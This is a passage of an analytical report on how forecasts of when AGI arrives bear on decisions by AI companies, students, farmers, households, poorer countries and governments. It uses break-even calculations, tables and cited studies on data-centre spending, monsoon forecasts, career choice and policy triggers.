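If the company orders now and demand comes late, it pays for two idle years and loses $20 billion. If it waits and demand comes early, it misses two years of profit at $6 billion a year, or $12 billion. With *p* as the chance that demand comes early, ordering now is better on average if

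12*p* > 20(1 − *p*)

so the break-even probability is 20/(20 + 12), or 62.5%. In general, it is the cost of building too early divided by the sum of the two costs.

Two things can change that figure a lot. A company that is late may permanently lose its customers to a rival, which might raise the cost of being late from $12 billion to $60 billion. A company without other income may not survive two idle years. If its business is worth $100 billion, losing it would raise the cost of being early from $20 billion to $120 billion.

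| Company | Cost of building too early ($bn) | Cost of building too late ($bn) | Break-even chance of early demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can absorb a loss and would keep its customers | 20 | 12 | 62.5% |
| Can absorb a loss but would lose its customers | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Could be ruined but would keep its customers | 120 | 12 | 91% |
| Could be ruined and would lose its customers | 120 | 60 | 67% |

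Meta, which has a very profitable advertising business, resembles the company in the second row. Anthropic is closer to the company in the last row. If the companies in these two rows both put the chance of early demand at 50%, the one in the second row should order now and the one in the last row should wait.

Companies also choose how much to order, and again the same forecast can lead to different decisions. A company should keep adding data centres as long as the chance of filling the next one is above its break-even probability. Suppose two companies both think demand in two years is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 data centres. A company with the costs in the first row should order about 37, while one with the costs in the second row should order 75.

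The fear of losing customers for good also weakens the usual case for waiting for better information. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that in a winner-takes-all race, a firm that delays may lose its chance to win. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the risks to AI firms as two-sided and future demand as extremely uncertain.

### What the spending would mean if it were rational

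These companies disclose their capital expenditure, meaning what they spend on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, but not their internal forecasts. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, and they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, according to Fitzgerald.

Wachter and Wachter tried to infer from such figures what the companies must believe. They looked at those four companies and Oracle, which together spent $155 billion in 2022 and, as of June 2026, were on course to spend about $755 billion that year. They asked how much more productive the AI sector would have to become for this spending to break even.

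They assumed that a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace it. This implies that the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. In the model, a company keeps buying until the last data centre just earns the return that its investors require, and the amount worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. So if productivity is multiplied by *m*, the companies will want 620*m* billion dollars of equipment.

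To get there between 2024 and 2027, they have to replace one year's wear on the old equipment, buy the additional equipment, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock. In billions of dollars, that costs

620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*]

Actual and expected spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. Setting the two equal gives an *m* of about 2.7. If the spending is rational, the companies must believe that the AI sector has become, or is becoming, about 2.7 times as productive.

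Newer figures hardly change this. The October plans of the four largest spenders are $30 billion to $50 billion above those in the paper, and Bank of America thinks spending by the big cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. With both changes, *m* is about 2.8. The assumed timing matters more. The formula assumes the companies buy all the additional equipment in the first year, though most of the spending comes late in the period. In Wachter and Wachter's slides, moving the purchases to the end of the period raises the factor to between 3.4 and 5.0.

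The inference fails if managers believe in the productivity gain but are wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. It also fails if managers don't believe in the gain and are spending to beat each other.

The second possibility undermines the method itself. Imagine two companies that each own 50 data centres, together just enough to meet demand. Each expects to drive the other out of business, so each expands to 100. Productivity has not risen, but because the amount of equipment has doubled, the formula would imply that productivity had doubled too.

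Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the problem and try to limit it by repeating the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor:

| Company | Spending in 2022 ($bn) | Spending in 2025 ($bn) | June forecast for 2026 ($bn) | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 91 | 180 | 3.1 |
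| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 6.1 |
| All five | 155 | 381 | 755 | 2.7 |

Every factor is at least 2, but this doesn't rule out a race. In the two-company example, the separate calculations would also give 2 for each company. Oracle's 6.1 could mean its managers are unusually optimistic about AI, or that they hope to take business from the other four.

Companies could also be spending less than they believe would be profitable. A firm with market power may limit its spending to keep prices high, and managers may avoid large bets because they could lose their jobs if the bets fail. In either case, the companies' actual belief would be higher than 2.7.

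### How much a race adds

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper from July, estimates how large the effect of racing might be. It models AI companies as contestants for a few dominant positions. New computing power lets a company serve new demand and take customers from its rivals, but taking customers adds nothing for the industry as a whole. If another dollar of computing power would create 70 cents of new revenue and take 50 cents from competitors, the company that spends it gains 20 cents, while the industry loses 30 cents. Its competitors face the same choice, so they all spend too much.

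Using company accounts and published deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The estimate rises to about three times the efficient level if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract few extra purchases. New capacity then brings in little new money, so most of what a company gains comes from its rivals.

The contest also rewards companies that commit early. To get ahead, they borrow or make circular deals, in which a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer that promises to buy its products. The paper finds that this rush makes a bust more likely. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies may all have to sell their AI chips at once, and few buyers outside the industry have any use for them. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and only a large gain in productivity can keep the boom going.

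The estimate is a rough correction to Wachter and Wachter's result. If the companies would have spent two thirds as much without a race, the formula gives a productivity factor of about 1.9 instead of 2.7. If they would have spent a third as much, the factor is about 1.2, and most of the apparent belief in a boom disappears. Both figures assume that the race began after 2022. If the companies were already overspending by the same proportion in 2022, the two excesses cancel out and the factor is still 2.7. The BIS figures come from a model with its own assumptions about demand and competition, so they are better evidence that racing increases spending than of how much it does.

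### Why spending doesn't reveal a date

Even without a race, a company could be spending this much without expecting AGI by 2030, so the factor of 2.7 isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Wachter and Wachter describe a scenario in which AI makes no further leap after the present one. Output by 2030 is then only about 5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, yet all the spending up to 2027 still pays for itself.

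Their more dramatic scenarios, in which AI adds up to 58 points by 2030, include one or two further leaps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give each leap a 50% chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not base the figure on what companies spend. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* therefore treats the 5-point scenario as the most useful for decisions and the others as extreme cases.

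Amodei's public predictions imply much more growth than the spending does. Wachter and Wachter calculate that his "country of geniuses", if it amounted to 300 million additional workers, would multiply the AI sector's output by about 22 from its level at the end of 2027. In their model, that would take about three more leaps. If companies were sure this was coming in 2028 and did not fear bankruptcy, they would presumably have ordered far more computing power, up to the limit of what suppliers could make.

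A company's spending therefore depends on its forecast, its fear of its rivals, its ability to survive a mistake, and what its suppliers can deliver. In February, someone ranking companies by spending might have concluded that Amodei expected AGI later than his competitors did, though he had just told Patel that it would probably arrive within one to three years.

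## People and countries with little capital

An AI company that gets the date wrong can lose hundreds of billions of dollars. Most people have no comparable sum to lose or invest, but an arrival forecast can still be useful to them because few people have only one option. An accounting student with no money for shares has some forty years of work ahead of him, and he can decide not to borrow for a course that won't pay for itself.

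People with little money can also, within limits, change where they live, how much they save, and how they vote or organise. The best evidence that they act on predicted arrival dates comes from a trial of rain forecasts.

### Farmers and the monsoon

Farmers in Telangana, in southern India, have to decide what to grow, and on how much land, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon gives them a longer and usually better season. When it has come three weeks late, cotton yields have fallen by about 7 to 12%. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what farmers do with a good forecast of the monsoon's arrival.

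The trial covered 250 villages, with about five farmers in each. The average household farmed 2.5 hectares, and its head had six years of schooling. In May 2022, the researchers offered the forecast to 497 households in 100 villages and nothing to 495 households in another 100, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by a research network that tests ways of reducing poverty. (In the other 50 villages, they offered insurance against a late monsoon.)

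The forecast of the monsoon's arrival came out about 40 days before the rains. Interviewers told the farmers that it had been within a week of the actual date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. To measure expectations, they gave each farmer ten beans to spread over the two-week periods in which the monsoon might arrive. In the villages with the forecast, expectations were 26% closer to the actual date than in the comparison villages.

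The forecast was for an average monsoon, so its meaning depended on what a farmer had expected before:

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast implied | Change in land farmed | Change in farm investment (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | A worse season than expected | −22% | −0.08 |
| Average monsoon | No surprise | None | None |
| Late monsoon | A better season than expected | +21% | +0.31 |

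The −0.08 could be due to chance, but the difference between the first group and the last almost certainly isn't. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Across all three groups, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or a little under a dollar a month. Floods in July obscured the effect on profits.

So people with little capital do act on an arrival date if they believe it and have something they can change. These farmers planted a fifth more land, which a landless labourer could not have done. J-PAL lists shortages of land, labour and credit among the reasons farmers might be unable to respond to a forecast.

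In 2025, India sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers for less than half a cent each, according to the Innovation Commission. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that 31 to 52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had changed their planting decisions. These surveys can't show how many would have changed their plans without the forecasts.

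Monsoon forecasts resemble AGI forecasts in that people have to act before the event. As Jina explains in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, it can be too late to change a crop or plant more land once the rain starts. In most other respects the farmers had an easier problem. The monsoon comes every year, so they could judge the forecast by its record, and they knew from experience what a late monsoon does to cotton. No one has a record of predicting AGI correctly, or any experience of how it would affect an occupation such as accounting.

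A farmer can also reasonably follow a forecast that is wrong by more than a week in about one year out of four, because the good years should make up for the bad ones. A student choosing a profession may have only one chance to get it right. Even with ten correct forecasts in a row, the farmers moved their expectations only about a quarter of the way toward what happened. A student has good reason to adjust less than that for a forecaster without a track record.

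### What to study

Suppose the accounting student could switch to nursing, but the extra year of study would cost him $40,000. Accounting pays $5,000 a year more than nursing until AI takes over the work of junior accountants. After that, nursing pays $25,000 a year more until machines can do nursing too.

If accounting jobs last for five years after he graduates, switching costs him $25,000 in pay plus the $40,000. He should switch if nursing outlasts accounting by more than 2.6 years (65/25). If accounting lasts for 15 years, nursing has to outlast it by more than 4.6 years. Moving the date by ten years changes the threshold by only two years. Knowing which job AI will take over first, and by how many years, is more useful to him than knowing either date.

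Rankings of jobs by their exposure to AI are a rough guide to the order in which AI will affect jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared six of these rankings and built a seventh from records of how people used Claude and ChatGPT in 2025. The rankings differed considerably. In an average of five of them, healthcare jobs had the best combination of high pay and low exposure.

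Rankings of jobs by exposure to AI don't show when the jobs will be affected, and an exposed job may still survive. If AI makes a service cheaper and customers then buy much more of it, firms may need more staff. In most of the rankings, exposed jobs also pay better, so a student who chooses a safer field may give up salary for protection he turns out not to need. He also needs the grades and the money to enter that field, and a 45-year-old with children may be unable to retrain at all.

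### The fall in computer science

American students are already leaving computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject fell by 12.4% in autumn 2026, according to preliminary figures from 46% of the institutions that supply data (Higher Ed Dive, *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%*, 2026). *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) reports that over two years undergraduate programmes have lost 18.4% of their students and graduate programmes 27.1%.

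Some of these students may be acting on forecasts, but they also have reasons that don't depend on forecasts. In 2024, 7% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed, about three percentage points above the overall rate. Matthew Holsapple, whose research centre collects the enrolment data, attributed the 2025 decline to the rise of AI, news of layoffs and a fall in foreign students, according to KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026). Economists disagree about whether AI is the main reason young people struggle to find work. Steele and Cruz describe a recent study that attributes more of the problem to remote work, which makes junior staff more expensive to train.

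A bad job market can be enough to reduce enrolment in these courses. Jacobs reports in *Computer science enrollment falls across the University of California* that the number of computer science students there has fallen 9% over two years, the first sustained fall since the dot-com bust of the early 2000s. An admissions consultant told a newspaper that parents now steer their children towards electrical or mechanical engineering instead. Nationally, engineering and health programmes each grew by more than 6% in 2026. Choosing engineering makes more sense for someone who has read that AI can write code than for someone who expects AI to do nearly all cognitive work by 2030.

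The most direct evidence that expectations matter comes from Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*. In October 2025, 16% of the students surveyed said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. The respondents came from a panel that anyone could join, and people can be wrong about their own motives. Gallup concluded that AI was not yet the main influence on students' choices. It didn't ask when students expected the impact, so a student who switched fields may have had no date in mind.

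### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% over the decade, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

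In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton called his prediction "way early". As AI made scans cheaper to read, he said, hospitals ordered more of them. If radiologists can read a scan in half the time but the number of scans doubles, hospitals need just as many radiologists. Hinton had also based his picture of the job on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

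Hinton's forecast of what AI could do was more accurate. He says regulators have approved around a hundred systems for interpreting scans. His mistake was to assume that a job would end as soon as AI gained the relevant capability.

In surveys, many medical students said the prospect of AI affected their interest in radiology. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI deters one sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* reports that, at 32 American medical schools, a sixth of the students who would have made radiology their first choice did not do so because of AI. Of 484 British students, 49% were less likely to consider radiology because of AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*. Other surveys found a weaker effect. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, under 10% of students said they would change their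 choice of specialty, and a third said they might. In a Canadian survey a decade after Hinton's advice, only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in how they ranked radiology, RT Medical reports.

This worry is hard to see in the training figures. HealthExec reports that applications to radiology programmes rose in the years when students told researchers about their fears. Radiology was also unpopular before Hinton spoke. *Radiology the end of the road* notes that 137 of about 1,000 American training places starting in July 2016 were at first unfilled. By 2025, programmes offered a record 1,208 places, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

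The students who took the advice were probably the most clearly harmed. Someone who started the five- or six-year specialist training in 2017 would have finished by about 2023, when radiologists were scarce and very well paid. Patients probably lost less, because radiology is now one of the most competitive specialties and other applicants could take those students' places. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, still worries that such fears will discourage students and make the shortage worse.

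The damage would have been much greater if hospitals had followed Hinton. Closing the training programmes for five years, at about 1,000 places a year, would have left the country with some 5,000 fewer radiologists. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) cites a count of 36,024 radiologists working in 2023, so the loss would have been about a seventh of that workforce. Once the programmes reopened, they would have taken another five years to produce any new radiologists.

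Radiology may not remain a safe career. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' careers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs would be reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't become AGI. By most definitions, AGI could do the rest of a radiologist's cognitive work. A doctor who begins specialist training in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033, by which time Hassabis and Kokotajlo expect AGI to exist.

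### Saving for the arrival

If AI eventually does all the work, a household's income will depend on what it owns instead of what it earns. Maresca modelled how people might behave if they expected this. In his model, AI labour replaces all human labour on the day transformative AI arrives, and each household gets control of some of it according to its wealth on that day:

lᵢ = (kᵢ/K)^λ ÷ average of (kⱼ/K)^λ over all households

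*lᵢ* is household *i*'s AI labour as a multiple of the average household's. *kᵢ* is its wealth when AI arrives, and *K* is the average wealth. *λ* measures how strongly a household's AI labour depends on its wealth. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same amount. If it is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much, and if it is 2, four times as much.

If two households have $100,000 each and only the first saves another $100,000, it gets two thirds of the AI labour when *λ* is 1, and four fifths when *λ* is 2. If both save another $100,000, each gets half, as it would have if neither had saved. Maresca compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best individually and both end up worse off.

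He ran the model with two sets of arrival dates, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on predictions from Metaculus. Productivity grows by 30% a year after arrival. The rates below are for the first year in which people hold these expectations:

| λ | One-year interest rate, Cotra's dates | One-year interest rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year interest rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year interest rate, Metaculus dates |
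|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

Interest rates rise in this case, although more saving usually lowers them. Only productive capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so a household that lends its money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share. It will lend only if the interest makes up for the loss.

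At first, households in the model save about 80% of what the economy produces. Maresca admits that this is extreme and that real people would respond less. He also assumes that everybody believes the forecasts, although he thinks the average household probably expects economic conditions to stay much as they are.

All the households in the model start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs, so they all save the same amount, and the model doesn't cover people who can't save. Its formula for dividing AI labour suggests that a forecast could leave such people worse off, because others act on it. If eight of ten equally wealthy households respond to a forecast by doubling their wealth before AI arrives, and the other two save nothing, each of the two gets 5.6% of the AI labour instead of 10% when *λ* is 1, and 2.9% when *λ* is 2.

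A household that can save $2,000 a year will have about $8,000 by the end of 2030, before interest. If it spends $38,000 a year, that would support it for two and a half months. By the end of 2050 it would have $48,000. A forecast of 2030 gives the household more reason to save quickly, but much less time to build up a useful amount. Whatever the forecast, it would need a few months' savings in case of ordinary unemployment.

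Some people may draw the opposite conclusion and stop saving for old age. Suppose a 25-year-old stops putting $2,000 a year into a pension for ten years because she expects AGI to make money irrelevant or kill her. If neither happens and her investments would have earned 5% a year above inflation, she will have about $109,000 less at 65.

Borrowing is riskier still. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument about interest rates implies that someone who expects to be rich or dead within a few years has a reason to borrow and spend now. But a person without property usually pays a high rate, and a debt of $10,000 at 20% grows to $62,000 in ten years if she repays nothing. If AI takes her job and she still owes the debt, acting on an accurate forecast of the date will have helped to ruin her. Whether she should save or borrow depends on whether she expects AGI to leave her rich, dead or unemployed,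 which she can't learn from a forecast of when it will arrive.

A person with little capital may be able to move. A tenant can leave a town that depends on office jobs more easily than a homeowner can, and has less to lose if house prices fall there. Moving to another country might matter more, since a government that taxes AI profits would probably share the money with its own citizens first. But moving abroad requires a visa, and becoming a citizen often takes five years or more, so it is already too late to start if AGI arrives in 2029.

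### Voting and organising

Maresca writes that *λ* could be 0 if, for example, a government gave every household an AI worker that exactly replaced its lost labour. A policy like this would help people who can't save far more than any change in their own spending. Whether they get it depends partly on what voters demand, and a forecast of an early arrival might lead voters to demand more.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on how people respond to forecasts of automation. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group was given no date. All participants then estimated when AI would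 automate their own job and other people's, and answered questions about their worries and policy.

Reading any of the three texts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but an earlier date generally didn't increase their concern. None of the texts increased support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 date raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than the earlier dates. If people doubted the 2026 date, they were right, since AI has not replaced most nurses or teachers.

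With about 600 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Participants gave their opinions after reading one short text, before the rapid progress of 2026, and the survey didn't track what they did afterwards. The farmers in Telangana got a forecast with a long track record and could act on it the same month, whereas an American who reads that AI will take her job in 2030 has no equally obvious next step.

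A similar experiment in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that employers who received information about automation were more likely to say they planned further training for their staff. These too were only stated plans, but an employer can carry them out without waiting for an election.

AI is still a minor issue for most voters. In May 2026, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI was not yet among the 20 issues most important to Americans, though in January it had been rising faster than any other issue. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies, and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why.

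An early date also leaves few chances to vote. Americans next elect a president in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. If Hassabis is right, AGI could arrive before then. Workers who want an agreement on severance pay or retraining face a similar deadline, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only while it still needs them. So the date could matter a great deal to a trade union, even if no single member can do much about it.

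### Countries without AI companies

A country with little computing power is in some ways like a household that can't save. Suppose it earns 3% of the world's wages but owns only 1% of the world's capital. Maresca didn't apply his formula to countries, but with *λ* at 1 the country would control 1% of the AI labour, so its share of the income from work would fall by two thirds. If the world economy then grew by 30% a year, the country would need a little over four years to regain its old income. The shortfall would come at the beginning, when its newly unemployed workers most need help.

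A country with little capital probably can't build its own AI industry in time if AGI arrives early, because even the largest AI companies have to order computing power years ahead. If AGI is two decades away, the government has time to train engineers and attract investors. If it is three years away, the money for that may do more good in hospitals and schools that can start using foreign AI systems at once.

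Many people in poorer countries are optimistic about AI. Steele and Cruz cite a 2025 survey of 47 countries in which 74% of Nigerians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. They suggest that people in emerging economies may see AI as improving workers' skills rather than replacing workers. Such help can be cheap. Sending monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in India cost under half a cent per farmer, or less than $190,000 in total.

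AI's effect on public finances depends on whose workers it replaces. Suppose a local bank pays a clerk $5,000 a year, and she pays $1,000 of it in tax. The bank replaces her with a foreign AI service that costs $1,000, and its profit rises by $4,000. The government can recover the lost $1,000 if it taxes that profit at 25% and actually collects the money. If the clerk instead works in a call centre for a foreign company, the saving goes abroad and her government has no added profit to tax. Early arrival would therefore hurt public finances much more in a country that exports office work than in one whose clerks serve local customers.

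Europe has more money but few of the largest AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* argues that Europe should plan for rapid job losses from AI as it plans for pandemics or energy disruptions, without being certain they will happen. A poorer country can make the same argument for a cheap plan. If a list of bank accounts for emergency payments costs $1 million and would avert $50 million of hardship if the job losses came, it is worth having as long as their probability is above 2%, so the government doesn't need to settle on a date first.

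A government can use forecasts to decide whether to fund projects that take years to pay for themselves. Suppose it could spend $50 million on a college for call-centre staff, which would open at the end of 2028 and add $10 million a year to the country's wages. The country would gain $30 million overall if AI took over the work at the end of 2036, but lose $30 million if that happened at the end of 2030. The project breaks even only if the jobs last until at least the end of 2033. If the government doubts they will last that long, it can choose not to build the college.

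## Governments: dates, warning signs and standing preparations

Governments can tax, spend and ban on a scale that no company can match, but their laws, budgets and new institutions take years. For example, a government can decide in an afternoon not to build a college, but it may need years to open one. Many of the people who approve these measures leave office before anyone can judge the results.

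The European Union, for example, sets its budget for seven years at a time. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that 90% of the current budget was tied to plans from 2019 and 2020, and that less than 4% was flexible. Laws can be slow too. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models, which the original proposal did not cover.

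Around the end of 2022, some people who work on AI governance concluded that national laws would probably do little good if AGI came before 2030. They thought campaigners would first have to win over the public, so it made more sense to work directly with the few companies likely to build AGI. Others replied that governments were unlikely to let a company train such a system without intervening. Whether a government can act in time depends largely on the measure, since some take only weeks.

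### Four presidential terms

Toby Ord divided Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 by US presidential term. The right-hand column rescales his figures for a president who takes office before AGI has arrived:

| Period | Chance of arrival | Chance if AGI has not arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
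| Later or never | 24% | |

Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so he would probably now give the early periods more.

The 28% chance is a reason for the present administration to take the steps it can take quickly with its existing powers. It could write contingency plans, hire people who can test AI models, and ask companies for access to models before release. These steps need so few resources that they would be worth taking even if the chance were much lower.

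The 35% is a reason to start on laws now, but the president who starts them may get little credit. Suppose a programme takes two years to prepare, costs $10 million, and averts a $40 million loss if AGI arrives in either of the next two terms. The chance of that is 48%, so the country gains $9.2 million on average. If the president begins in January 2027, the programme will be ready just as he leaves office, and his successor will benefit from what he paid for. She has a 49% chance of facing AGI during her term, and anything she starts herself will take another two years.

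A new regulator with its own trained inspectors might take six years to build. If work began in January 2027, the chance of finishing before AGI arrived would be 37%, the sum of the last two shares. That is above the break-even chance for many projects, but the president who approved it would have left office by the time it opened.

The 24% is a reason to put expiry dates on emergency powers. If Congress granted such powers in 2027 and AGI took more than ten years, several administrations would hold them without the emergency they were meant for. A renewal vote every few years would limit the danger.

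### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for anyone who regulates a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first a government could change the technology easily, but it doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

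A forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 gives a minister a rough idea of how long she can keep learning before she has to act. She still doesn't know whether the AI will mostly replace accountants, help criminals or do something nobody has thought of.

Suppose a law takes two years to pass and helps only if it is in force before AGI arrives. If a minister starts in January 2027, she has a 72% chance of being in time under Kokotajlo's distribution. If she waits until January 2031 to see how AI develops, the chance falls to 37%. Waiting therefore makes sense only if what she learns in those four years would make the law about twice as good. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of arrival by 2039 at only about 20%. On that forecast, she would lose at most a fifth of the law's value by waiting, and a law 25% better would make up for the loss.

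Collingridge put little hope in better prediction and advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct later. For an AI law, this might mean letting a regulator update the technical thresholds instead of writing them into the statute.

Sarma and colleagues think forecasts are useful for two reasons. Some of the trends behind them, such as the growth of computing power and investment, carry real information about the near future, and making a forecast forces officials to work out their options. They think officials should prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. An official who plans for an early arrival may discover that a measure she would need takes three years to set up, which is worth knowing whenever AGI arrives.

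They put much less trust in specific years, and call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That may be true for someone deciding whether to take AGI seriously at all, but the difference matters to a minister whose law takes effect in January 2029, because the law would come too late if AGI arrived in 2027.

### Three ways to prepare the same policy

Suppose the minister wants a system that can send emergency payments to people who lose their jobs to AI. The law, the software and the staff take three years and cost $300 million. Once finished, the system costs $50 million a year to keep idle. Every year of mass layoffs without it causes $1 billion of hardship that it would have prevented. It is January 2027, and she has three ways to use a forecast:

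- **Plan for the likeliest date.** She expects layoffs to begin in January 2031, so she starts building in January 2028.
- **Build now.** She starts at once and keeps the system ready for whenever it is needed.
- **Wait for a trigger.** She writes into law that building starts when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Sarma and colleagues suggest this as a sign that officials should rethink plans based on late arrival. Suppose it happens two years before the layoffs.

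She could also do some of the work now and the rest after the trigger. For $60 million she could pass the law and compile a list of bank accounts within two years, then keep the list current for $5 million a year. The remaining work would take one more year and $240 million.

The table gives the total cost up to the time the layoffs begin, plus any hardship before the system is ready, in millions of dollars:

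| Mass layoffs begin | Plan for 2031 | Build now | Wait for trigger | Groundwork now, rest on trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 2,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| January 2032 | 350 | 400 | 1,300 | 355 |
| January 2040 | 750 | 800 | 1,300 | 395 |
| Not before 2050 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 0 | 165 |

Planning for 2031 saves only $50 million compared with building now, and costs an extra $1 billion if mass layoffs come by January 2030. The one-year delay is worth it only if the chance of such layoffs is below about 5%. Only a very good forecaster could establish that, and AGI forecasters have no track record yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They want regular forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that officials can at least learn who is usually right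 about those.

If she builds now, she may pay staff to sit idle for 20 years. Her successors may close the system after a few quiet years, just before it is needed. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who points to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any spending on precautions, at the expense of present needs.

Collingridge's problem also applies here, because she would design the system before knowing how AI affects jobs. Sarma and colleagues found no validated model that predicts economic effects from what AI can do. Unemployment insurance, for example, usually pays people who have lost a job, so it would pay the accounting student nothing if firms mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates.

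A trigger can go off at the wrong time. In 2020, researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90% and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. A legislator in 2021 could reasonably have chosen a score of 85% as the sign that office jobs were in danger. GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023, yet in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still saw no effect of AI in aggregate economic statistics. The payment system would have been ready from 2026 but unused.

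AI companies also hold much of the evidence for other possible triggers, such as the share of AI research that AI does by itself. They may be reluctant to disclose it if they expect regulation to follow.

For employment policy, Sarma and colleagues would have governments respond to observable economic effects, such as layoffs and falling wages. This avoids false alarms but gives no warning. If governments start building a payment system only when mass layoffs begin, the total cost is $3.3 billion, because people go three years without payments. If the groundwork is already done and the layoffs come in 2040, the total is about $1.36 billion. Building the system now would cost $800 million. Sarma and colleagues accept that governments have to build such systems in advance, even if they pay out only after the damage appears.

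For security, however, they would base measures mainly on pre-release tests of what AI models can do, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

They also advise against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy much. Officials argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. But a trigger that only prompts officials to reconsider is easy to ignore. A law could instead require parliament to vote within 60 days on whether to start building. A false alarm would then do little harm, and ministers could not quietly ignore a real one.

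### When officials cite a date

In her budget speech on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. The revision moved the expected date from after the next three seven-year budgets to before the first of them begins.

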